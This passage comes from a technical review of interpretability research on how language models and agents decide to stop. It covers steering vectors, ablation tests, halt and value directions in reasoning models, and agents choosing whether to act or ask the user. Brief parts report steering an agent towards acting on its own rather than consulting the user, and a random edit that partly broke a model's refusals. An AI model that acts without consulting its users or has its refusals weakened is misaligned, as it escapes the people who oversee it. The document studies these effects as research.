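where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate, and a result near 1 or above is a warning that the error may be as large as the estimate. For the betting agent it is about 4. Adding the term to the estimate only brings the predicted drop to 10 points, still far from 88, which is why Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides a large edit into small steps and recalculates at each one. They trace most of the error to the layers that come after the patched component, so inspecting the component alone does not show whether to trust its estimate.

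Attribution patching's errors can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. A sensible routine is to screen all the features with attribution patching, then actually edit the shortlisted features and any others whose estimates look unreliable.

### Why adding and removing are separate tests

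If adding a direction makes the agent quit, the direction can produce quitting. Removing the direction tests whether the agent's normal quitting depends on it, which it does if the agent then keeps playing. A direction can pass either test without passing the other.

An agent might quit when its balance is low *or* the round is late. Adding the "low balance" feature early in a game would make it quit, but removing the feature in a late round would change nothing, because the round number is enough. Another agent might quit only when its balance is low *and* it has just lost several bets. Removing either feature would keep it playing, but adding just one to a game that has neither would not make it quit. Heimersheim and Nanda use both kinds of circuit to argue that researchers should patch in both directions, restoring a behaviour in one experiment and breaking it in another. They also warn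 that networks can contain backup components, which take over when another component fails. In one experiment they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing the original component made it look much less important than it was.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports both tests on one behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that involved conflicting values, and on 42 of them it mostly asked a clarifying question instead of answering. The direction was a difference of means between the two kinds of request, taken at layer 40 just before the reply began. It came from half of the requests, and the other 50 served as the test:

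| Dose | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask instead of answering | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median activation at that layer had a length of 12.1, so the strongest doses were about as large as the activation. The removal test is stronger evidence, because it only takes out what was already in the model's activations. Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of such replies from 21 to 9 out of 50. With the two halves swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 such replies, even though it changed the wording of most replies. The direction can therefore produce the questions, and most of the model's usual questions depend on it, but those that remained after removal must have had another cause.

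Removing a direction does not remove the information it carried. In the toy model, deleting $b$ fixes every stake at 0.10, but a probe can still recover the old value from $a$. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found the same in small networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced one transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe fitted to the edited activations was as accurate as the original.

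Removing one direction can also miss a real cause, because the model may read the same information from another. To address this, Jiang fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all of these directions together reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. If removing a single losing-streak direction does not change an agent's quitting, the agent may still be using its record of losses.

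### Choosing the layer and the tokens

An edit before the last layer can make a real cause look irrelevant if it comes before the model has assembled the relevant information, or after other components have already used it. In the last layer success is trivial, since pushing towards the output matrix's row for "Stop" always makes that word more likely. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to move the correct option of a multiple-choice question from A to B. The effect was strongest around layers 10–15 and weaker or less consistent before and after them.

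Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, the probe was most accurate several layers after the one where deleting its direction did the most damage. Editing a single layer may not be enough. When Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's activation at one layer with the activation from the correct prompt, the effect was less than 2% of that from replacing it at that layer and all later ones.

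Lee and colleagues first edited layer 22, where they had read the risk signal, and the wager did not change. They then moved a window of several consecutive layers through the network to find where edits worked best, and settled on layers 16–21 in Gemma and 14–19 in LLaMA for the slot machine. Such a search can select a result that occurred by chance, so they measured LLaMA's final effect in a fresh run. Edits along the direction used to read risk from SAE features also failed inside the window, so the layer was not the only problem.

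Which tokens are edited matters just as much. A model picks its first word using the activation at the last token of the prompt, so an edit that applies only to generated text comes after that choice. Yap steered an agent towards acting on its own instead of asking the user for help. Editing both the prompt and the generated text raised the number of actions it took by about one standard deviation ($d = 1.01$), and editing only the prompt raised it by 0.61. Editing only the generated text, with the same vector and dose, had no detectable effect. Yap concludes that this model commits to asking or acting while it reads the prompt. The exact token also mattered in the multiple-choice experiment, where steering the second-to-last token could change the answer but steering the last token had little effect at any layer.

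The usable steering strength also depends on which tokens are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists maximum steering factors for Gemma of 5 when steering every prompt token, 50 for the last prompt token alone, and 3 for all prompt and output tokens. If a factor of 5 fails on the last token alone, researchers could therefore still try factors up to ten times larger. Lee and colleagues edited every prompt token and every generation step, which makes it unlikely that they missed the important token but disturbs more of the computation. Researchers can instead edit only where the feature is active. *From Activation to Intervention* does this with images, editing the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's total activity.

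A failed edit is easier to interpret when the same procedure has succeeded on something else. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) checked their demanding test by steering two models from English into French. Both models passed, which showed that the test could be passed.

### What a sound test includes

Researchers can choose from so many directions, layers, tokens and doses that some combination will probably change the agent's behaviour by luck, so they need to fix their predictions and pass mark in advance here too. Lee and colleagues predicted the sign of the effect for 12 combinations of direction and gambling game. They set aside two in advance as doubtful and required eight of the other ten to succeed. Only seven succeeded, and the researchers reported that the result fell short.

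Planning ahead can also reveal that a test has too few controls to reach its significance threshold. Luo and colleagues wanted a corrected p-value below 0.01 on comparisons with three families of control directions. With 100 directions in each family, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, and correcting for three comparisons raises it to about 0.03. They needed at least 299 directions per family and used 320.

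**Testing several doses of both signs helps show that a direction controls a behaviour.** If a direction controls quitting, a positive dose should make quitting more common and a negative dose less common, unless the rate is already near 0% or 100%. General damage to the network would not be expected to reverse with the sign. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B towards telling the truth instead of agreeing with the user. Their direction moved the score by 4.23, and its opposite moved it by −3.90. Several doses are needed because effects do not always grow steadily with the dose. Yap's vector for eagerness to use tools raised the share of scenarios with no tool calls from 38% to 58% at a dose of 2, but lowered it to 26% at a dose of 3.

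**Norm-matched random directions.** These show what any disturbance of the same length would do. Lee and colleagues fit a line to the bet against the dose and compare its slope with the slopes for random directions:

$$z = \frac{\text{slope}_u - \text{mean slope}_{\text{random}}}{\text{standard deviation}_{\text{random}}}$$

The main test used 20 random directions on Gemma but only five on LLaMA, so the LLaMA score is rougher. The steered model needs to be compared with randomly edited models as well as the unedited one, because random edits can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction lowered the rate of story events labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random edits made some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese into English.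 Very large edits are especially risky. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one of three random directions partly broke a model's refusals when the edit was larger than the activation, so the main experiments use edits no larger than the activation.

Outperforming random directions is still fairly weak evidence that a direction causes the behaviour. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one under test, so it rarely affects anything relevant to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues added two harder comparisons. One drew random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other rebuilt the steering direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. The steering direction had an effect of 4.23, far above the 95th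 percentile for ordinary random directions (2.35) but only just above the 95th percentiles for the high-variance directions (3.84) and the rebuilt directions (4.12). Four of the 320 rebuilt directions had a larger effect than the original, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it. The rebuilt directions are a demanding but imperfect comparison, because many of them still contain much of the direction under test.

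Edits of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted every edit until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

**Paired runs.** Each dose should start from the same game states with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices. Otherwise, a difference in luck between two sets of games could look like an effect of the edit. Pairing also lets researchers count only the cases that changed. In the first half of the Llama removal test, 14 replies changed from asking to answering and 2 changed the other way. If the edit had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

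$$p = \frac{2\,(1 + 16 + 120)}{2^{16}} \approx 0.004$$

**Checking that the output is still readable** is vital in research on stopping, because a model that produces nonsense also stops betting, searching and asking questions. At a dose of 2, Yap's autonomy vector reduced requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At a dose of 5, the agent made no requests for help but also no other tool calls, so counting only requests for help would have led to choosing a dose at which the agent no longer worked.

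Lee and colleagues included a dose in the slot-machine experiment only if at least 80% of Gemma's replies, or 50% of LLaMA's, contained a readable wager. The threshold for LLaMA is lenient because up to half of its replies could be excluded, and the rest might not be typical. A study can show how much its result depends on unreadable replies by reporting them as a separate outcome and recalculating the result with all of them counted as stops.

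An edit that makes an agent quit may also change unrelated behaviours, such as making it more cautious, shortening its replies or making it worse at arithmetic. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that steering even a single SAE feature usually has side effects, and measures how widely each edit changes other features. Yap scored every vector on all five traits in the study, and each vector affected at least one other trait at least as much as its own.

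*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B explain things with analogies. On creative-writing prompts that did not call for analogies, the vector still made the model use more of them and lengthened its average reply from 49 to 57 tokens, though the text stayed fluent. For a feature thought to control quitting a slot machine, a comparable check would apply the edit at the same strength while the agent writes code, answers a factual question or works through a long task. If the agent also gives up on those, the edit affects stopping in general and has little to do with gambling.

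## What makes a reasoning model keep thinking or answer?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between a start marker and an end marker. The end marker is an ordinary token, so the model could stop thinking at any step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a definition of the problem, a first attempt, one or more rounds of reconsideration and a final decision. The lengths of the definition and the decision vary little across tasks, so most of the variation in total length comes from reconsideration.

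Reasoning models often start to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and much of this reconsideration adds little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised eight such words and phrases in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which saved about 1,000 tokens per response with minimal loss of accuracy. Extra checking can also make answers less accurate. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted "Wait, let me double check." each time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about to give its final answer, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell by 30.5 percentage points.

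*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) measured how long DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, keeps reasoning after it has an answer. The model's estimated confidence in the correct answer levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same runs continued to about 3,700. Stopping each run at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%, because further reasoning changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on only 5.1%.

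Such confidence estimates can rise too early. An estimate based only on the first token of the correct answer may reflect the expected format before the model has done any work on the problem. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore also cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model answer and graded the result. The forced-answer point is the earliest point at which this answer is correct. It shows when the model could have stopped safely, but finding it requires the correct answer, so the model itself may have had no way to detect it.

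### Three things a stopping direction could mean

A direction that separates early reasoning from late reasoning could carry at least three kinds of information. In a successful solution they all tend to rise together, but they make different predictions:

| Possible meaning | When the reading should be high | What adding the direction should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I am right" | After correct work, early or late | Raise stated confidence and reduce checking |
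| "I am near the end" | Late in the working, right or wrong | Bring on the concluding steps |
| "Emit the end marker" | Just before the marker | Raise the marker's score, with little effect on the words before it |

### The value axis

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the value of a state is the reward the system can expect from that point on. Jiang and colleagues intended the value axis, the direction from their word-preference experiment, to capture a similar signal in Qwen3-8B.

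To build it, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the only feedback after each is +1 or −1. The player works out the criterion between the second and sixth paragraphs, and every first attempt after that succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues computed the axis from the first paragraph after the discovery. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, success is assured once the dash appears. They ran the text through Qwen, subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it, and averaged the differences over all the conversations.

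The axis at layers 21–22 separated tokens before the decisive point from tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to build it. But the "after" tokens also come later in the paragraph, so the score doesn't show whether the axis tracks value or position.

Position is a less likely explanation for the results on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. After Qwen had written a solution, Jiang and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct. The value reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the reading was higher on "no". Readings just before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75. The reading also dropped sharply just before a backtracking phrase. These results fit a signal of confidence, but a confident model can be wrong, and the confidence scores came from Qwen's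 own replies.

A test on 225 programming problems came closer to measuring correctness. Qwen's readings on the axis were generally higher for correct solutions than for corrupted ones. The gap was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines ($d = 1.05$) or replaced variable names with single letters ($d = 0.69$), and smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't break a program, so the axis must partly track how orderly or familiar the code looks.

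Jiang and colleagues then steered along the axis at layer 21, across both the prompt and the generated text. They gave Qwen partial AIME solutions and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Positive doses made Qwen answer "yes" more often, and negative doses less often. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so steering was not simply promoting the word "yes". Positive doses also reduced the share of solutions that backtracked, and negative doses increased it. In programming, positive doses produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, while negative doses produced long, rambling comments about the code.

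These effects show that the axis is a cause of Qwen's persistence with an approach, but there is little sign that it makes the model stop. Multiplying the axis by the output matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes. The top 30 include Chinese expressions for "go further", "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but not the end marker.

#### Value and choice

In the word-preference experiment, the models' choices were only loosely related to the value readings. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised the rate at which the models picked the favoured word from 27% to 88%, but the share of trials in which that word had the highest value reading rose only from 21% to 36.2%. After training, the models picked the favoured word even though another word had a higher reading in at least roughly half of the trials.

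The raised value did affect other tasks. When the prompt told 20 of these models to use their favoured word in variable names, they wrote shorter code with fewer comments, while unrelated words made little difference. In models that had learned to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

Steering along the value axis at a word in the user's list of options did not make the original model more likely to choose that word. The selection rate was highest, at about 38%, near zero steering and fell in both directions. Steering along a different direction, the "boundary axis", raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues built this axis by contrasting the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion, before any positive feedback, with the paragraph after the first +1. They suggest that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, while the value axis tracks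 the model's confidence in its own writing. These results leave open whether either signal amounts to an objective.

### The halt vector

Jayabahu and Adeleke rebuilt the value axis in their 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with the halt vector, a direction taken from mathematical reasoning. They split each correct solution into chunks and measured the probability of the correct answer's first token after each chunk. The lock-on point is the first chunk from which this probability stays at 0.9 or above. To compute the halt vector, they subtracted each solution's average activation before that point from its average activation after it, then averaged the differences over 457 solutions.

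They had first compared correct and incorrect solutions. The resulting direction separated the two with an AUC of 0.955 at layer 0, before the network had computed anything, so it probably reflected features of the problem's text. Comparing early and late tokens of the same solution holds the problem constant. The halt vector separated these tokens with an AUC of only 0.573 at layer 0, which reached 0.758 at layer 18.

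A drawback of this design is that the groups now differ in position. Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge that steering along the halt vector pushes the model towards what it does late in a solution, committing to an answer and stopping. The reading also keeps rising well after the forced-answer point, where a signal of having the answer would be expected to level off. It is therefore better described as a signal of being near the end.

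#### Stopping without an answer

Steering at layer 18 controlled length most strongly. Over doses from −50% to +50% of the average activation length, the correlation between dose and reasoning length was −0.82. Three of the doses show what happened to accuracy:

| Dose at layer 18 | Median reasoning tokens | Runs that ended | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,746 | 80% | 72% |
| +10% | 3,256 | 83% | 56% |
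| +25% | 18 | 89% | 12% |

At +25%, the model stops reasoning almost immediately and usually answers incorrectly, so the direction can make the model stop even when it has no reason to.

The value axis had a correlation of only +0.09 with length. Jayabahu and Adeleke measured this alongside a test at layer 6, where the halt vector's correlation was −0.60, so comparing +0.09 with −0.82 exaggerates the difference. Layer 6 may also be a poor place to test the value axis, because Jiang and colleagues found that its direction in Qwen3-8B changed almost completely after layer 13, which suggests that the value signal forms later. The +0.09 result shows that not every edit of that size shortens reasoning, but it does not contradict the effects on confidence and backtracking in Qwen3-8B, since it comes from another model and measures length.

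#### Training the model to stop

Constant steering stops the model at the wrong time. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore used the forced-answer point to supply the timing. They took 24 problems on which the model could have stopped early and trained small additions to the weights of layers 0–18, leaving the later layers unchanged. At each reasoning token $t$, the target for the layer-18 activation was

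$$h^*_t = h^{\text{base}}_t + s_t\,c\,u$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}_t$ is the original model's activation, $u$ is the halt vector scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the steering strength, set to 25% of the average activation length. The schedule $s_t$ reaches its maximum at the forced-answer point and stays there. The training loss combined the distance from this target with the usual next-token loss.

The trained model needs no steering while it runs. It used 25% fewer reasoning tokens on the training problems and 20–24% fewer on five unseen sets, where accuracy changed by −2.0 to +2.7 percentage points. On two AIME sets, the share of runs that hit the token limit fell from 31–38% to 6–9%. The model also cut more reasoning from problems where more could be removed (correlation 0.70 across 100 new problems), so it had learned more than a fixed length limit.

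This experiment compares the directions more fairly, because each was tested at layer 18 with the same strength and schedule. Replacing the halt vector with the value axis shortened reasoning on the training problems by only 4%, and replacing it with a random direction lengthened reasoning by 10%.

A simpler objective failed. It rewarded the model for having a large activation component along the halt vector, instead of setting a target for the whole activation. The most strongly trained version reasoned for 43% longer, its accuracy fell from 81% to 57%, and the share of its runs that reached the end marker fell from 95% to 61%.

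An objective that depends only on the activation's component along $u$ leaves the rest of the activation free to change. In the earlier example with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, steering produced the activation $(8, 14)$, whose component along $u$ is 16. The activation $(20, 5)$ is far from $(8, 14)$ but has the same component, so the objective scores them equally. The later layers use the whole activation and may produce quite different results from each. The target $h^*_t$ rules out $(20, 5)$ because it specifies every coordinate.

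Jayabahu and Adeleke's measurements fit this explanation. For each unit of movement along the halt vector, the component-only models moved at least 5.22 units in other directions, compared with at most 3.66 for models trained on the whole activation. Models that moved further in other directions also tended to be less accurate. To test the cause, the researchers added a penalty on this movement to the component-only objective. The penalty almost eliminated movement along the halt vector as well, so the test was inconclusive.

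### Features around the word "Wait"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and scored each feature by how much of its activity fell close to ten reasoning words, such as "wait" and "maybe". The score favoured features that responded to many of these words rather than just one. Of the 200 highest-scoring features, they judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

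They then steered the model with individual features, adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Some results show how weakly length and accuracy are connected:

| Feature | Reasoning tokens on MATH-500 (thousands) | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.9 | 93.2% | 53.3% |
| 16778 | 4.7 | 94.0% | 56.7% |
| 61104 | 3.6 | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| 3942 | 3.4 | 93.0% | 56.7% |

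Feature 16778 lengthened reasoning by about a fifth on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The largest accuracy gain on AIME 2024 came from feature 61104, which slightly shortened the reasoning. That gain was four more correct answers on a test of only 30 questions. Feature 3942 shortened reasoning on all three of the study's benchmarks but lowered accuracy on one, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50.0% to 46.5%.

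A feature that lengthens reasoning may do so merely by making the model write "Wait" more often. When Ma and colleagues ran their word-insertion test on Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the inserted words increased the activation of 77 of the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning and 59 of the top 100 for reasoning on general questions. Ma and colleagues ranked features by effect size, so their lists may not include the features that Galichin and colleagues steered.

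Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour such words. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation contains a fixed cue, such as "Wait", and a varying part spread over $n$ dimensions. The dictionary has a separate direction for the cue and for each of these dimensions. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then reduces the size of every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If the varying part has a typical length of $b$, the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

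$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Suppose the cue has a size of 1 and the varying part has a length of about 1, spread over 100 dimensions, so its entries are typically around 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks to 0.8 while most of the other entries become zero. Here $u = 2$, so at most about 5% of the varying part's squared length survives. The SAE would keep a clear "Wait" feature and lose most of whatever made the model reconsider. This result depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread out in this way.

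#### Before the word appears

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model's activations just before it writes "Wait". They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, here DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "Wait", and kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

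Many of the features that raised the probability of "Wait" seemed to control little more than the word itself. Strong positive steering often produced "WaitWait", and negative steering removed the word from the text. The features that lowered the probability were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning and another on final answers, while others made the model express uncertainty or return to its original approach. Troitskii and colleagues also found features that made the model wrap up when steered in one direction and keep reasoning when steered in the other. These descriptions come partly from steering on a single prompt about prime numbers, so they may not hold more widely.

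A larger test on 100 problems from MATH-500 suggests that "Wait" is an unreliable measure of reasoning. The researchers steered the first 100 tokens with one of four features. Three had lowered the probability of "Wait", yet steering with them increased the median length by 21–39%, and accuracy stayed within three points of the 81% baseline. The model can evidently keep reconsidering without writing "Wait". The fourth feature, which had raised the probability of "Wait", lengthened solutions by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%.

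Other methods choose directions by their effect on whole patterns of reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports directions that increase or decrease backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in two distilled models. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first keep only the SAE features that raise the scores of words linked to a strategy, which removes over 99% of the dictionary. They then rank the remaining features by how well steering with them produces the strategy. This second step matters because a feature can promote the word "Wait" without making the model check anything. Switching strategies this way turned some failed solutions into correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

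### Being right and being nearly finished

Sun and colleagues separated these two kinds of information within one family of models. They had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B number their reasoning steps and put a marker before the final answer, then recorded the activations just before each step and just before the marker. Linear probes could tell these activations apart. They call the region that the activations occupy just before the answer the termination subspace.

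A probe for whether the model was almost finished, trained on school maths, reached accuracies of 0.99 on MATH-500 and 0.98 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy was 0.92 when the prompt asked for no particular format. Predicting whether the final answer would be *correct* was harder. A predictor using the last steps had an AUC of 0.87 on school maths, but only 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. The signs that the model is almost finished are thus much more consistent across tasks than the signs that its answer is right, so a single "I am right" signal would not explain both results.

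Steering supports the same distinction. Sun and colleagues computed the average difference between the activation before the answer and the activations before the earlier steps. Adding this difference to the model's activations shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Accuracy changed by only around 1% at strengths up to 0.4, where 1 means adding the full average difference. Beyond about 0.8 the model fell into repetitive loops, so any extra length was not extra reasoning. Because the answer activation came from the token just before the answer marker, the direction may represent both being near the end of the reasoning and preparing to write the marker.

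Progress signals from earlier in the reasoning cannot simply reflect that the model is about to end its solution. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a linear model that predicts how far a language model is through its reasoning. Shifting the language model's activations along the direction the linear model learned controls the length of the reasoning. The survey also describes a linear model that predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that starts the reasoning. The language model has not begun a solution at that point, so the prediction must rest on something else, such as the apparent difficulty of the problem.

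### Is it just the end marker?

These directions seem to do more than change the end marker's score. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering towards longer reasoning lowered that score but also raised the scores of words associated with reflection. Multiplying the end marker's score by a constant did not reproduce the effect of steering. A factor of 2 made the answers far too long in one 7-billion-parameter model, and a factor of 0.8 easily led to garbled output. The paper concludes that the change in the marker's score is a result of the model's planning.

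The test is crude because doubling a score raises it if it is positive but lowers it if it is negative. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* also describes a method that does end reasoning earlier by adjusting the marker's score. Changing the output can therefore shorten reasoning, but it does not reproduce every effect of steering an earlier layer.

### Models that recognise the end but do not reach it

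Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs, can keep a reasoning model from stopping. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several models and retested them on problems that the originals had solved. Increasing the share of zero weights in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen from 50% to 60% raised the share of MATH-500 runs that never ended from 3.8% to 16.8%. Wrong final answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

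At 60% pruning, 41% of the endless runs contained the right answer, which typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens of a 16,384-token limit. Quadrupling the limit recovered at most three more correct solutions in any setting.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruned models could still recognise a stopping point. They gave the models the original model's successful reasoning and measured the probability of the end marker where the original had stopped. On MATH-500, this probability was still 92% in the 7-billion-parameter model at 60% pruning. The model could therefore recognise where the original's reasoning ended, although its own reasoning often failed to reach a stopping point. At 70% pruning the probability dropped to 4%, so heavy pruning damages recognition too.

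The pruned model tends to loop when it writes its own text. When it continued the original model's solutions to AIME problems at 60% pruning, a repetitive paragraph was followed by another 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the original model. Having the correct answer in the text is not enough to end the reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues used these failures to build a direction with better controls than an early-versus-late contrast. They took solutions that had already established the correct answer and had a pruned model continue each one several times from exactly the same text. The direction is the average activation of the continuations that ended minus the average of those that hit the limit. They averaged only up to the point where the original model had stopped, so that long loops wouldn't dominate. Both groups start from the same problem, answer and position, so they differ mainly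 in whether the model moves on or repeats itself.

In 16 of 18 comparisons, adding this direction raised the share of runs that ended. It also improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points and changed the reasoning before the end. In the 7-billion-parameter model at 60% pruning, the number of paragraphs that opened with a reconsideration word fell from 12.3 to 5.8 per 1,000 tokens, which would not be expected from an edit that only promoted the end marker. "Move on" describes the direction better than any of the three meanings in the table, although some of the activations came from just before the marker and may include preparation to write it.

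A more direct test would vary one possible meaning of a direction while holding the others fixed. Researchers could compare readings on right and wrong solutions of equal length, or place the same correct solution early in one text and late in another. They could then steer with each direction and record stated confidence, further checking and the end marker's score separately. The main steering tests of the value axis have measured confidence and backtracking, while those of the halt vector have measured length and accuracy. Running both sets of tests on both directions in one model would show whether confidence and stopping have separate controls.

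## What makes a model keep working, hand the task back or leave?

After an agent finishes thinking, it must choose whether to use a tool, ask the user for help, decline the request or, if the software allows it, end the conversation. Yap tested features behind the choice between acting and asking for help in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

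### Acting or asking

Yap trained nine SAEs at four depths of the model and built a steering vector for each of five traits by mapping a probe's weights back through the SAE's decoder. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference, and "risk calibration", meaning willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty. The agent worked through 50 scenarios, such as coding and research tasks, in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The experiment had 1,800 runs across one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, and each run lasted at most five turns.

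Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and it never ran code. The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. At a dose of 2, it raised the number of tool calls other than questions by about one standard deviation, and almost half of all calls ran code. The tool-use vector also made the agent more active at a dose of 3, but 88% of the resulting calls were web searches. At its best dose, the persistence vector made the agent ask somewhat fewer questions ($d = -0.45$, $p = 0.056$), but this result fell far short of the significance threshold of 0.0014 that Yap set to allow for 35 comparisons.

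Yap also measured how each vector affected the other traits. These are the effects at a dose of 2, in standard deviations:

| Vector added | Probe $R^2$ | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.792 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Deference | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Persistence | 0.561 | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
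| Risk calibration | 0.795 | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 |

All five vectors made the agent ask the user questions less often, and Yap concludes that they mainly change a single tendency to act instead of asking. The table supports this for only three of them. The persistence and risk vectors reduced questions the most, but a run with no tool calls also counts as a run without a question, and these two vectors barely increased other tool calls and made the runs shorter. They seem to have made the agent do less of everything. Oddly, adding the deference vector made the agent less deferential.

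None of the 35 conditions used a random direction or a negative dose. Asking the user was the agent's most common action, so perhaps almost any large disturbance would make it ask less often. This could explain much of what the five vectors have in common, but it is a poor explanation for the autonomy vector, which increased other tool calls sevenfold and led the agent to run code.

### Equally good predictors, different effects

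In Yap's study, the probes for risk calibration and tool use predicted their labels almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use, but steering with their vectors had different effects. Both probes read the same SAE at layer 21, and their vectors had similar lengths and were nearly perpendicular. At a dose of 3, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario, although the number varied so much between runs that $d$ was only 0.39. The risk vector did not clearly increase these calls, since its effect of 0.26 at a dose of 2 was not statistically significant. It mostly suppressed activity, raising the share of scenarios without any tool call from 38% to 70%.

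This comparison rules out some simple explanations for the failure, such as a weak probe or a layer that is unsuitable for steering in general. Yap goes too far in calling the risk direction causally inert, because adding it clearly made the agent ask fewer questions, though little else replaced them.

Yap's labels may explain this result, because they record only whether a prompt was written to encourage or suppress a trait. The model could represent "this task calls for boldness" very clearly even if its choice of tools depends on something else.

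*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar failure. A nonlinear readout of the last few reasoning tokens predicted how firmly an agent was committed to its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.771 on held-out runs. The length of the reasoning alone gave 0.644, so much of the readout's accuracy may not require access to the agent's decision. Steering along a direction associated with an action worked no better than steering along a random direction of the same size. But no direction is known to steer that model successfully, so the problem may lie in the steering method itself.

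Steering could also fail because of when the vector is added. Adding Yap's autonomy vector only to generated text had no detectable effect, though with 50 scenarios per condition the test could have missed a modest one. At a dose of 2, the effect on tool calls other than questions was $d$ = 0.02 (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.4).

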